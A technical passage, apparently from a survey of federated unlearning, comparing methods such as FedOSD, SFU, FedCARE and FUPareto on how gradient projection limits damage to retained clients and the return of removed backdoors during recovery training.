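The inner product $g_k\cdot d$ multiplies the two vectors weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the update raises client $k$'s loss and so conflicts with that client. In gradient ascent, $d$ is the gradient $g_c$ of the target client's loss, so client $k$'s loss changes by $\eta\, g_k\cdot g_c$. Ascent therefore harms the clients whose gradients point the same way as the target client's.

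Pan and colleagues say that two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. In their definition, the target client's gradient comes from the loss it minimises in order to forget, and it points roughly opposite to $g_c$. The clients that conflict with the target during unlearning are therefore the ones whose gradients agreed with $g_c$ during training.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. Both clients' losses are lowest at $a = 4$, but the best value of $b$ is 0 for the retained client and 2 for the target client:

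$$F_r = \tfrac12\big[(a-4)^2 + b^2\big], \qquad F_c = \tfrac12\big[(a-4)^2 + (b-2)^2\big]$$

Partway through training, at $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, both losses are 2.5. The gradients are $g_r = (-2, 1)$ and $g_c = (-2, -1)$. The shared weight contributes +4 to their inner product and the other weight contributes −1, for a total of 3. An ascent step with $\eta = 0.1$ should therefore raise the retained client's loss by about 0.3. The actual rise is 0.325, because the loss is curved.

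If the two clients finish training together, the model settles at $a = 4$ and $b = 1$. The gradients there are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. Their inner product is −1, so the first ascent step lowers the retained client's loss. Whenever the clients' weighted gradients cancel exactly, a small ascent step lowers the retained clients' average loss, though it may raise the loss of some of them.

But ascent is unstable. If training had stopped at $a = 3.9$, ascent with a step size of 0.1 would increase the distance from 4 by 10% at each step, and after 50 steps $a$ would be about −7.7. Moving $a$ away from 4 effectively raises the target client's loss, but both clients need $a$ to be near 4.

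### How many clients are in conflict

Pan and colleagues counted how many of nine retained clients conflicted with the update direction per round, on average. Each client held a fifth of the classes. The table gives that average, followed by the percentage accuracy on the retained clients' data immediately after unlearning.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – / 96.3 | – / 39.4 |
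| EWC-SGA | 7.45 / 52.7 | 7.95 / 9.3 |
| Projected ascent | 7.38 / 53.5 | 7.92 / 9.0 |
| FedRecovery | 3.00 / 71.6 | 1.00 / 21.4 |
| FedOSD | 0 / 92.4 | 0 / 36.9 |

The two ascent methods conflicted with the most clients and did the most damage. However, the count doesn't measure the size of each conflict. On CIFAR-100, FedRecovery conflicted with only one client, yet retained accuracy fell by almost half, perhaps because the method makes its whole correction in a single round. The way FedOSD chooses its direction guarantees that it conflicts with no clients, but accuracy still fell by 3.9 points on MNIST and 2.5 on CIFAR-100.

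Unlearning can also harm some retained clients much more than others, which average accuracy doesn't show. In a CIFAR-10 test where each client held half of the classes, the original model scored between 62.9% and 68.3% on every retained client's data. After projected ascent, accuracy averaged 38.8% but ranged from 0% for one client to 88.9% for another. The model had probably stopped predicting the target client's classes, which would make it useless for clients with the same classes and more accurate for clients with the others. FedOSD's range was narrower, from 43.3% to 80.3%, but still much wider than before unlearning.

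### The closest direction that avoids conflict

FedOSD combines a bounded unlearning loss with a choice of direction that has a zero inner product with every retained client's gradient. Many directions meet this condition, because there are far more weights than clients. The server picks the one closest to $u$, the direction in which the target client's own training would move the weights. With the retained gradients as the rows of a matrix $G$, the result is

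$$d \;\propto\; u - G^{\top}(GG^{\top})^{+}G\,u$$

The subtracted term is the part of $u$ that a combination of the retained gradients could produce. The symbol $+$ marks the pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when some of those gradients are redundant. The server then stretches $d$ to the length of $u$.

In the two-weight example, with $u = g_c$, the server subtracts three fifths of $g_r$, which leaves $(-0.8, -1.6)$. Stretching this gives $(-1, -2)$.

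| Move from $a = 2$, $b = 1$ | Retained client's loss | Target client's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| One ascent step of 0.1 | 2.83 | 3.03 |
| One orthogonal step of 0.1 | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| One orthogonal step of 1 | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| Ten orthogonal steps of 0.1, with new gradients each time | 3.00 | 8.76 |

The short orthogonal step avoids nearly all the damage and keeps most of the rise in the target client's loss. The long step doubles the retained client's loss, even though the first-order formula predicts no change. Ten short steps achieve almost as much forgetting as the long one with a fifth of the damage, because the server corrects the direction between steps.

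The projection doesn't indicate when to stop. A model retrained to convergence on the retained client's data would have $a = 4$ and $b = 0$. The target client's loss would then be 2.0, which is lower than at the start, so every move in the table is over-forgetting.

With nine retained clients, the server only has to invert a nine-by-nine matrix, and its work on CIFAR-100 took 0.77 seconds. But every retained client has to train in every unlearning round, and the server must receive each client's gradient separately, so it can't use cryptography that reveals only their sum. Over 200 rounds, FedOSD took the clients 644 seconds, compared with 613 for retraining. It saves time only because retraining needs more than 200 rounds to reach full accuracy.

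### Separating the effects of the direction

Pan and colleagues kept the bounded loss and replaced the direction in three ways. Each client held half of the classes. Each table cell shows the backdoor success rate, then the retained accuracy, both measured immediately after unlearning.

| Direction | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.7 / 86.9 | 75.4 / 65.8 | 43.3 / 43.7 |
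| Closest orthogonal (FedOSD) | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 60.2 | 0 / 39.9 |
| Target client's own, unprojected (M2) | 0 / 31.7 | 0 / 39.1 | 0 / 26.7 |
| Lowers every client's loss (M3) | 83.5 / 88.6 | 33.1 / 69.7 | 15.9 / 47.6 |
| Random orthogonal (M4) | 4.6 / 69.3 | 0.9 / 56.6 | 0.4 / 36.0 |

Projection raised retained accuracy by 13 to 49 points. The bounded loss helped more, since on all three datasets it left higher accuracy without projection than plain ascent did with it. Ascent probably takes steps that are too long for a first-order condition to protect the other clients, as in the example.

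Moving the weights in a random orthogonal direction caused less forgetting and more damage than moving them in the closest orthogonal direction. The random direction avoids first-order conflict just as well, but much of the movement does not help remove the backdoor, and any movement of the weights can reduce accuracy.

In M3, which had the most surprising result, the server looked for a direction that would lower the target client's unlearning loss and all the retained clients' losses together. Retained accuracy rose above its original level because the clients were in effect training further, but on Fashion-MNIST the backdoor still worked 83.5% of the time.

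#### Why a direction that is good for everyone runs out

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUPareto*, explain the failure (Pan is one of the authors). Early in unlearning, the gradients conflict only mildly and a common descent direction exists. Later the model reaches a Pareto-stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i g_i = 0, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

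When a weighted average of the gradients is zero, no direction can lower every loss to first order. Such a direction would have a negative inner product with each gradient, but the weighted average of those inner products must be zero. The search stops at such a point, even if the backdoor still works.

FUPareto moves in a direction that lowers every loss, trying progressively shorter steps until every client reports a sufficient fall. If even the shortest step fails, the next round projects the departing clients' gradients, as FedOSD does, and accepts a step that lowers only their unlearning losses. FUPareto then tries again to lower every loss.

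In a CIFAR-100 test with 20 clients, FUGAS, which relies on common descent alone, kept retained accuracy at its original 46.0% but lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 51.7% to 33.5%. FedOSD lowered it to 1.0% with 46.9% retained accuracy, and FUPareto lowered it to 0.3% with 47.5%. FUPareto's lead in retained accuracy was larger when five clients left at once, at 46.0% compared with 43.2% for FedOSD. On traffic signs, FedOSD retained more accuracy, at 95.3% compared with 94.0% for FUPareto.

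Removing the projection from FUPareto lowered retained accuracy from 63.9% to 43.6% on CIFAR-10 when three of ten clients left. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' ablation. Comparing FUPareto with the original model, which scored 60.6%, is less useful because FUPareto's common-descent steps also give the retained clients extra training.

### Protecting the model's outputs

SFU, the method in *Subspace Based Federated Unlearning*, was originally designed to preserve each layer's outputs directly. A layer with weights $W$ turns an input $x$ into $Wx$. If the server changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the output becomes $Wx + \Delta W x$, which is unchanged when $\Delta W x = 0$. For example, changing a pair of weights from (2, 1) to (3, 0) leaves the output for (1, 1) at 3 but raises the output for (1, 0) from 2 to 3. This condition is exact for changes of any size, unlike the condition on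 gradients.

The server can't protect every retained input, because those inputs may vary in every direction and leave none in which it can change the model. SFU therefore protects only the directions in which they vary most. Each retained client runs some examples through the model, records the inputs to every layer, multiplies them by a secret factor and sends them to the server. The server extracts the main directions and removes the parts of the target client's ascent update that lie along them.

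The 2023 preprint tested this on ten clients with similar data, one of which had planted a backdoor. Each cell gives test accuracy and backdoor success rate after unlearning. The ascent method limited the gradient's size but did not use projection.

| Data and network | Original accuracy | Ascent | SFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.3 | 92.3 / 19.3 | 99.3 / 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 72.8 | 57.5 / 0.4 | 57.8 / 0 |
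| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 76.1 | 73.6 / 66.0 | 44.6 / 0 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional | 37.5 | 20.1 / 1.4 | 36.3 / 0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 39.7 | 37.6 / 6.7 | 26.8 / 0 |

SFU always removed the backdoor, but it protected accuracy in only some of the tests. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the projection made almost no difference.

Pan and colleagues tried to reproduce SFU on Fashion-MNIST and got much worse results. Retained accuracy fell from 85.2% to 34.5% when each client held two classes, and from 86.9% to 21.8% when each held five. They argue that examples from the retained clients can't represent all of those clients' data, and that anyone who receives the scaled inputs can easily recover the originals. They also object that the derivation ignores biases, the constants a layer adds to its outputs. Changing a bias shifts the output for every input.

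The objection about privacy is strong, since multiplying an image by one number leaves it recognisable. A server could handle biases by leaving them unchanged. The failed reproduction is harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues took a single batch from each retained client, so they may have protected too few directions. They also allowed up to 100 unlearning rounds, whereas SFU makes one update, and small errors could have accumulated if they repeated that update.

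The version of *Subspace Based Federated Unlearning* (SFU) published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 instead requires the update to be orthogonal to the retained clients' gradient descent directions, and each client trains for only one round. This makes SFU similar to a single round of FedOSD, so the failed reproduction is weak evidence about the published method.

### Projecting without the retained clients

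Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *FedCARE*, let the target client do the projection alone. The server first trains a small generator, which produces synthetic images that the global model assigns to a chosen class. The target client uses these images in place of the retained clients' data. At each ascent step, it computes a reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ on a batch of them and moves in the direction

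$$d = g_c - \frac{\max(0,\; g_c\cdot g_{\text{ref}})}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\; g_{\text{ref}}$$

If ascent would raise the loss on the synthetic images, the client removes the part of the ascent direction that raises it. Otherwise, the client leaves the direction unchanged, whereas FedOSD would also remove the part that lowers the loss.

On unevenly divided CIFAR-10, the projection raised accuracy on the classes that the target client didn't hold from 77.2% to 81.3%, close to the retrained model's 81.6%. It also prevented over-forgetting of the classes the client did hold, where accuracy was 67.0% without the projection, 78.5% with it, and 78.6% after retraining. Recovery training contributed to these results, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that retained performance can still fall during the ascent.

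FedCARE is more practical for a federation of phones because no other client has to take part in the ascent. But it protects one average gradient instead of one for each client, so the model could still get worse for a group with unusual data. The generator also learns from a model that contains the target client's contribution. If only the target client supplied a class, the synthetic images would include that class, and the projection would help preserve what the model should forget. When the request is to remove a class, FedCARE leaves that class out of the synthetic images. To do the same when removing a client, the server would have to identify the classes that only that client supplied.

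### When clients are nearly identical, and when one holds a class alone

FedOSD did well even when each client held a random share of CIFAR-100. Such nearly identical data should be the hardest case for projection, because the retained gradients then contain almost everything in the target client's gradient. Under FedOSD, retained accuracy fell from 48.5% to 43.1%, and the backdoor stopped working. Projected ascent left accuracy at 1.7%.

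The backdoor makes this test easier than it looks, because it gave the target client's gradient a large part that no honest client's gradient shared. SFU's tests with similar data had the same advantage. If the target client had honest data like everyone else's, the projection would leave little except the effects of its particular examples and random batch noise. FedOSD would then stretch that remainder to the full length of the original update, even though the model should hardly change. Pan and colleagues didn't test such a client. Li and colleagues left evenly divided data out of the main FedCARE comparison because overlapping data tend to make results look too good.

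Removing a client is a different problem when no other client holds its class. In *Split Federated Unlearning* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026), ten clients held entirely different MNIST labels, and the network was divided between the clients and a server. When both parts were retrained without the target client, the new model scored 0% on that client's data. In this case, it is right to drive the probability of the client's label to zero, as FedOSD's loss does.

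Retained clients can lose accuracy even when every client has its own classes, because their images share strokes and textures with the removed class. Pan and colleagues tested this setting on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The earlier methods reduced some retained clients' accuracy to nearly zero, while FedOSD preserved accuracy better.

### What orthogonality cannot guarantee

Moving the model in a direction orthogonal to the other clients' gradients protects only the clients whose gradients the server has. If ten of a hundred clients take part in a round, no constraint specifically protects the other ninety. Clients that do take part are only partly protected, because each client's gradient is an average over all its data. A client's average loss can stay constant while the model gets worse at recognising lorries and better at recognising ships.

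FedOSD's gradients are approximate too. When a client makes one pass through its data, Pan and colleagues divide its update by its learning rate and treat the result as its gradient. With 6,000 MNIST images and batches of 200, one pass takes 30 steps, so FedOSD's update direction is orthogonal to a pseudo-gradient rather than to the gradient at the current weights. This approximation may not matter much in practice. When clients made five passes instead of one on evenly divided Fashion-MNIST, retained accuracy was still 88.9% with FedOSD, compared with 89.8% before unlearning.

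Orthogonality between task vectors offers even less protection, as Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found with simulated robots in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*. They started from a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, and subtracted task vectors for skills such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a stove. After each subtraction, the robot attempted all ten skills 20 times each. With a coefficient of 1, five subtractions suppressed the target skill and left the others working to some extent, three failed to suppress the target skill, and two disabled every skill.

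They then chose a coefficient for each of the five subtractions that had worked and tried new starting positions. All five target skills failed in all 20 attempts, but the other skills kept only 52% of their original success rate on average. That figure ranged from 4% to 78% across the subtractions, and four of the five completely disabled at least one skill that should have survived.

The ten task vectors were almost orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.011, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. This did not predict which skills would survive. That may be because, in the first-order formula, the damage to a skill depends on the inner product of the subtracted vector with the gradient of that skill's loss, not with that skill's task vector. In another group of tasks, which all involved picking up an object and putting it in a basket, the vectors were about as close to orthogonal,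 but the other skills' success rate fell to 5.8%. SATA's collapse on photographs of similar cars may have had a related cause.

Using retained data doesn't always reduce the damage. Wang and colleagues compared several methods for removing one skill from a model. After task-vector subtraction, the other nine skills succeeded 73.9% of the time. Two methods also used data for those nine skills. One did better, at 88.3%, but the other did worse, at 66.1%, and completely disabled one of the nine. Plain ascent, which used no data for the nine skills, disabled them all. These tests used one simulated environment and mostly one training run, and they removed skills from a central model instead of clients from a federation.

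Any method that protects the prediction loss can still damage a robot's skills, because the robot's first small error changes what its camera shows next, and errors can build up over a whole task. In one comparison, a weight change that disabled both tested skills raised the loss less than a subtraction that disabled only the intended skill.

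## Return of the removed behaviour during recovery training

Recovery training follows nearly every reversal, because a reversal usually makes the model less accurate for the remaining clients. Most federations would continue training anyway, since those clients still want a better model. But the training rounds that restore accuracy can also bring back the removed behaviour.

Pan and colleagues noticed that performance on the target client's data often improves during recovery, and give two possible causes. The first is that the retained clients hold similar data, from which the model can learn to handle the target client's examples. A retrained model does the same, so this needs no remedy. The second is model reversion, in which training moves the weights back towards the original model and so recovers what it had learned from the target client.

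A model with three weights shows how the removed behaviour can return. The model classifies ordinary images correctly when $a + c = 1$. Weight $b$ detects a backdoor trigger, and the backdoor's strength is $a \times b$. The original model has $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, so ordinary classification and the backdoor both work. Suppose reversing the client's updates lowers $a$ to 0. This disables both but leaves $b$ at 1. The retained clients' images contain no trigger, so they give no gradient for $b$. Training on them raises $a$ and $c$ equally, until both are 0.5. This restores ordinary classification, but it also restores the backdoor at half strength. The distance from the original weights falls from 1 to 0.71 during this training.

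### Telling reversion from generalisation

Forget accuracy rises during recovery training whether the model is learning from the retained clients' data or recovering what it learned from the target client. If it rises from 20% to 58%, and the retrained model also scores 58%, the retained clients' data may explain the whole rise. A backdoor helps distinguish the two causes, because the model can't learn it from the retained clients' data. If the backdoor success rate climbs well above the retrained model's, the model must be recovering something it learned from the target client.

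The removed behaviour can return without showing up in forget accuracy at all. In one test by Li and colleagues, the model recovered by ordinary training had 77.5% accuracy on the target client's classes, compared with 78.6% for the retrained model, but the backdoor still worked 45.8% of the time.

The influence of honest data can also return during further training. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues trained image classifiers centrally and made them forget unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. Accuracy on those pictures was about 50% after unlearning. Further training on only the retained pictures raised it to nearly 100% for many of the methods they tried, while a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50% after the same extra training. When the forgotten pictures were typical, unlearned and retrained models behaved alike.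 A client with unusual data may therefore have much more to lose from this kind of reversion than one whose data resemble everyone else's.

### How far the backdoors came back

The table shows backdoor success rates in per cent from Pan and colleagues' experiments, right after unlearning and after recovery training. MoDe trains a second model from scratch and uses it to guide changes to the first.

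| Method | Fashion-MNIST, two classes each | Fashion-MNIST, even | CIFAR-10, two classes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.1 | 89.3 | 89.7 |
| Retrained | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.7 |
| FedRecovery | 63.7 → 96.0 | 49.8 → 80.6 | 15.6 → 78.5 |
| EWC-SGA | 0 → 93.5 | 10.1 → 37.8 | 0 → 58.1 |
| Projected ascent | 0 → 85.7 | 10.1 → 19.9 | 0 → 66.2 |
| MoDe | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 14.5 → 6.0 |
| FedOSD | 0 → 2.3 | 0 → 0.4 | 0 → 2.7 |

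Projected ascent appears to have removed the backdoor in the first column, but the backdoor returns almost in full during recovery. Over the same period, accuracy on the retained clients' data climbs from 22.7% to 83.7%, as an operator would hope. FedRecovery's 96.0% has a different cause, since its subtraction had left most of the backdoor in place. FedOSD's small rise is harmless because its rate started at zero, below the retrained model's, and ended within two or three points of the retrained model's rate.

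MoDe also avoided reversion, but in the first column it recovered only 74.4% accuracy on the retained data, compared with 85.1% for FedOSD and 85.2% for the original model. SFU rose from 0% to 54.7% in the same setting in Pan and colleagues' reproduction.

These results help explain why Halimi and colleagues reported such low backdoor rates for projected ascent. They stopped after one to five recovery rounds, whereas Pan and colleagues allowed around a hundred. The number of clients also matters. With fifty clients on CIFAR-10, the original backdoor worked only 8.5% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the retrained model, so there was very little backdoor behaviour to return.

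Pan and colleagues also plotted each model's distance from the original weights throughout the CIFAR-10 runs. During recovery, the distance shrank for FedRecovery, EWC-SGA and projected ascent as their backdoor rates rose. It did not shrink for FedOSD. The curves are consistent with the backdoor returning because the model moves back toward its original weights, but they can't establish this on their own, because the methods differ in many other ways.

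### Blocking the way back

FedOSD prevents reversion by editing the retained clients' gradients. Let $w_{\text{orig}}$ be the weights before unlearning, and let $r = w - w_{\text{orig}}$ be the displacement from them. A step of gradient descent moves the weights by a multiple of $-g_k$, so it shortens the distance to the original model when $g_k \cdot r > 0$. In that case client $k$ removes the part responsible:

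$$g_k' = g_k - \frac{g_k\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$$

The client then scales $g_k'$ up to the length of $g_k$ and sends it to the server. If $g_k$ doesn't point back toward $w_{\text{orig}}$, the client leaves it unchanged. This way, no update can reduce the distance to $w_{\text{orig}}$.

In the three-weight model, the projection prevents the first recovery step after the reversal from raising $a$, because that would move the model straight back toward the original. The step therefore raises only $c$. As $c$ grows, $a$ can rise a little without bringing the model any closer to the original. With small steps, training ends at about $a = 0.29$ and $c = 0.71$. Ordinary images work, and the backdoor returns at 29% of its strength instead of 50%, so the projection limits the return but doesn't prevent it.

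The ablation M5 tests the effect of the projection alone by following FedOSD's normal unlearning stage with ordinary recovery training. Each client held half of the classes. The cells give backdoor success rate and then retained accuracy after recovery.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.7 / 86.9 | 75.4 / 65.8 | 43.3 / 43.7 |
| Projected ascent | 74.5 / 87.5 | 60.2 / 65.8 | 23.7 / 45.5 |
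| FedOSD without projection in recovery (M5) | 24.4 / 87.8 | 34.0 / 65.5 | 13.8 / 46.2 |
| FedOSD | 2.1 / 87.4 | 2.4 / 65.9 | 5.6 / 45.8 |

Only the projection changed between the last two rows of the table, so they are good evidence that reversion is real and that the projection reduces it. The unlearning stage also matters, because even without the projection, much less of the backdoor returned after FedOSD than after projected ascent. One likely reason is that FedOSD damaged the model less, so the retained clients had less to repair.

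### What the projection costs

In these tests the projection changed retained accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Each client needs to compute only an inner product and a subtraction per round. Clients can do this before sending their updates, so this stage would also work with cryptography that hides individual updates. But every retained client needs a copy of the original weights until recovery ends, so an operator legally required to erase someone's data would have to keep circulating the model that contains that person's influence.

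The projection causes a bigger problem when the reversal goes too far. In the one-weight model, the original weight was 6 and the retrained weight is 2. If the reversal overshoots to 0, recovery has to raise the weight to 2, which also moves it towards 6. The projection therefore removes the whole update, and the weight stays at 0. A neural network has many other directions available, but after over-forgetting, the path to the retrained model may still lead partly back towards the original.

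The same example contradicts Pan and colleagues' argument that, for strongly convex losses, projected recovery reaches the best weights for the retained clients. The one-weight loss is strongly convex, yet recovery gets stuck. Their convergence proof treats the difference between the projected and unprojected gradients as zero on average, although the projection always removes movement in the same direction. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental.

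### Whether distance is the right thing to control

Some evidence supports treating a small weight distance from the original model as a warning sign that removed behaviour may return. Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned models whose weights were further from the original's were more resistant to the return of forgotten examples. They built new methods that push the weights away from the original, and these produced more resistant models than methods that change only a model's outputs or internal representations.

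Two very different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. Mahdavi and colleagues cite this symmetry, and the complicated shape of the loss, as reasons to compare models by their outputs. A rule that keeps a model's weights at a distance from their original values therefore can't guarantee that the model will behave differently.

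Moving the model a given distance from the original also doesn't ensure that the right weights have changed. In the three-weight model, lowering $b$ from 1 to 0 moves the model as far as lowering $a$ does, but it destroys the trigger detector without affecting ordinary images. The retained clients therefore have nothing to repair, and their gradients would not raise $b$ again.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, make this argument for language models. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the input the weight receives. If that input is active on the forgotten text but inactive on the retained text, training on the retained text can't change the weight. Their score measures whether an unlearning update is concentrated on such weights or on weights that matter for the retained text.

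They compared their score with the plain distance each model had moved, using 30 unlearned models, then trained the models further on a mixture of forgotten and retained text. The rank correlation with the amount of forgotten text that returned was −0.78 for their score and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. Without the models made by their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. In one comparison at similar usefulness, less forgotten text returned after their method, which moved the model 81 units, than after an older pruning method, which moved it 121.

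The evidence isn't from federated learning, and the score poorly ranks methods that change nearly all the weights slightly, as gradient ascent does. It still suggests that FedOSD's projection addresses a symptom rather than the cause. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) offers similar evidence from the geometry of the loss. Models in the same low-loss region can differ substantially in how much they reveal about training data, so moving to another region is neither clearly necessary nor clearly sufficient.

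### Freezing the features

In FedCARE, Li and colleagues restrict recovery more tightly. They divide the network into a backbone, which turns an image into features, and a head, which turns the features into a label. After the target client's ascent, the retained clients freeze the backbone and train only the head for a few rounds. They can adjust how the model uses its features but can't rebuild features that the ascent removed.

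The server then filters the averaged change to the head. If $h$ is the original head and $h^*$ the head after unlearning, the rollback direction is $v = (h - h^*)/\lVert h - h^*\rVert$, and the server applies

$$\Delta h_{\text{safe}} = \Delta h - \max(0,\ \Delta h\cdot v)\,v$$

Unlike FedOSD's direction, $v$ stays fixed throughout recovery. FedOSD keeps the weights outside a sphere around the original model, but the weights can still move around the sphere to its far side. FedCARE keeps the head on one side of a flat boundary through $h^*$, which rules out more of the space.

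Li and colleagues removed each safeguard in turn on unevenly divided CIFAR-10:

| Recovery | Backdoor success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.8 |
| Filter only, backbone free to change | 29.6 |
| Frozen backbone only | 20.7 |
| Both | 0 |

(The text gives 36.6% for the second row.) Both parts help, and the frozen backbone appears to matter more. Freezing the backbone also makes recovery faster. In the main backdoor test, FedCARE took 200 seconds and FedOSD took 479, and both ended with a backdoor success rate of zero. NoT ended at 38.6%, much worse than in Khalil and colleagues' own test, where it matched the retrained model.

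Freezing the backbone works only if the ascent has not badly damaged its features, so FedCARE also limits the ascent. The retained clients will presumably train the whole network again at some point, and they could then change the backbone as before. The results end with the protected rounds, so they don't show whether the backdoor returns later.

### When PUF's recovery ends

Mora and colleagues end recovery as soon as the model's test accuracy passes the retrained model's. This suits a comparison of speed because every method has to reach the same accuracy, but it leaves several things unmeasured.

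Mora and colleagues plot forget accuracy during recovery for some clients, but the main omission is the training that a working federation would continue afterwards. More training without the target client could remove more of its influence, or it could bring back what the reversal had suppressed. Their tests used no backdoors, so they had no direct measure of reversion. On evenly divided CIFAR-100, forget accuracy ended more than four points above the retrained model's. This final figure doesn't show whether the reversal had removed too little or recovery had restored some of what was removed.

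The rule also compares methods after different amounts of training. In that setting, projected ascent needed about three times as many recovery rounds as PUF's special round did, so the removed behaviour had more time to return. Test accuracy also fluctuates from round to round, so a single unusually high result can end recovery early. A more informative comparison would run every method for the same long period and record forget accuracy and a backdoor rate throughout.

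#### What the client's absence does by itself

Any forgetting after reversal and recovery has to be compared with what would have happened if the client had simply left. Mora and colleagues include this baseline, which they call "Natural", in their tuning experiments. Taken literally, their stopping rule would allow the baseline no further training on evenly divided CIFAR-100, because the original model's test accuracy (59.9%) is already higher than the retrained model's (58.3%).

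The paper plots the baseline without giving numbers, but reports that NoT did only slightly better in one setting. If that also holds for the even split, where NoT followed by recovery closed 43% of the gap to the retrained model, the client's absence alone would have closed somewhat less than 43%. PUF closed about 80%, so as much as half of the forgetting credited to it might have happened without any reversal.

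Khalil and colleagues report figures for the same baseline with ten clients holding similar data. The last column estimates how much of the gap closed without a reversal, assuming that the original model fitted the target client's images as well as the final model fits the retained clients' images.

| Network and data | Retained clients' training images (%) | Target client's images, no reversal (%) | Target client's images, retrained (%) | Estimated share of gap closed |
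|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 85.6 | 83.1 | 73% |
| Small network, CIFAR-100 | 73.7 | 56.1 | 53.3 | 86% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99.5 | 97.4 | 87.7 | 18% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 99.9 | 88.8 | 60.0 | 28% |
| Vision transformer, Caltech-101 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 48.3 | 11% |

The small networks can't fit every client's images at once, so the clients' updates pull the weights in different directions. When one client leaves, the remaining updates move the weights toward values that better fit the other clients' images, as in the one-weight model. The larger networks fit nearly every training image, so the retained clients' gradients are already close to zero and further training does little to make the model forget any client's images.

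A theorem by Khalil and colleagues makes this more precise. Unlearning should widen the gap between the model's loss on the target client's data and its loss on the retained data. Suppose that moving the weights by one unit changes this gap by at most $M$. For continuous training without random noise, the time needed satisfies

$$t \ \ge\ \frac{(\text{change in the gap})^2}{M^2 \times (\text{fall in the retained loss})}$$

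Gradient descent can move the weights far in a short time only if the loss can fall a long way. A converged model's loss can barely fall, so the model forgets a client slowly when training simply continues without that client's data. Negating the client's updates makes faster movement possible when it raises the loss on the remaining clients' data. But the theorem gives only a minimum time for the movement and doesn't constrain its direction, so recovery training can return the weights to where they were before the negation.

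The removed behaviour may have returned during recovery training after projected ascent on the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. After ascent and recovery, the model classified 97.7% of the target client's images correctly, slightly more than the 97.4% it scored with no reversal.

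## Testing whether traces of the client remain

A residual trace is any difference from the retrained model that reveals that the target client took part in training. The obvious kind is leftover knowledge, such as a backdoor that still works or unusual confidence on the client's photographs. Over-forgetting also leaves a trace. If the model has a moderate loss on most pictures of bicycles but a very high loss on one client's, an observer can guess whose pictures the server tried to remove.

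Some differences reveal nothing about the client. Two retraining runs differ by chance, and NoT damages the model in the same way whoever leaves.

An observer who has both the original model and the unlearned one can also learn about the removed client by comparing them. This leak falls outside the definition because it occurs even when the server retrains from scratch, but it still matters to a client that wants nobody to know it took part.

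### What accuracy and backdoors miss

Forget accuracy measures only whether the model's top label is right, so a model whose confidence in a label drops from 99% to 60% scores the same as before. Some other measures don't need a retrained model for reference, but they can reward over-forgetting. For example, Romandini and colleagues describe one that compares the model's outputs on the removed data with uniform guessing and treats a distance of zero as complete forgetting.

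A backdoor's disappearance shows only that the trigger has stopped working. Pan and colleagues used backdoors to evaluate FedOSD. In *FedQUIT*, Mora, Valerio and colleagues (2024) tested FedOSD on unpoisoned data, with CIFAR-100 divided evenly among ten clients. They measured each model after recovery training had restored its test accuracy. The last two rows give the share of the target client's examples that two simple membership inference attacks flagged as training data.

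| Measure (%) | Original | Retrained | Projected ascent | NoT | FedOSD | FedQUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 79.8 | 58.0 | 72.8 | 70.5 | 71.1 | 59.4 |
| Flagged by confidence | 78.2 | 55.6 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 70.9 | 60.6 |
| Flagged by loss | 71.4 | 48.8 | 63.0 | 63.3 | 61.6 | 51.8 |

FedOSD closed only 40% of the gap in forget accuracy. (The accuracies for projected ascent and NoT are the same as in the PUF paper, which has the same lead author, so they don't count as a second confirmation.)

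FedQUIT itself came much closer to the retrained model. In this method, the departing client trains the model to imitate the current global model's outputs on the client's data, after replacing the correct label's score with the lowest score that any label received. Forget accuracy ended 1.4 points above the retrained model's, so the removal would have looked nearly perfect to someone who checked only accuracy, but the share of examples flagged by the confidence-based attack was still 5 points higher than it should have been.

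### Re-tests of projected ascent and NoT

Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues, who propose a competing method in *f-FUM*, also tested removing a client with honest data. They gave every method the same number of communication phases and kept the model version with the highest validation accuracy. Their attack score is the average of how often the attack recognises removed examples and how often it correctly rejects test images. Random guessing gives 50%. Each cell below shows test accuracy followed by the attack score, from experiments with ten clients.

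| Data | Accuracy before removal | Projected ascent | NoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 | 99.2 / 50.0 | 95.3 / 49.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.6 | 80.2 / 54.0 | 41.2 / 48.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 78.9 / 64.8 | 73.5 / 52.8 |

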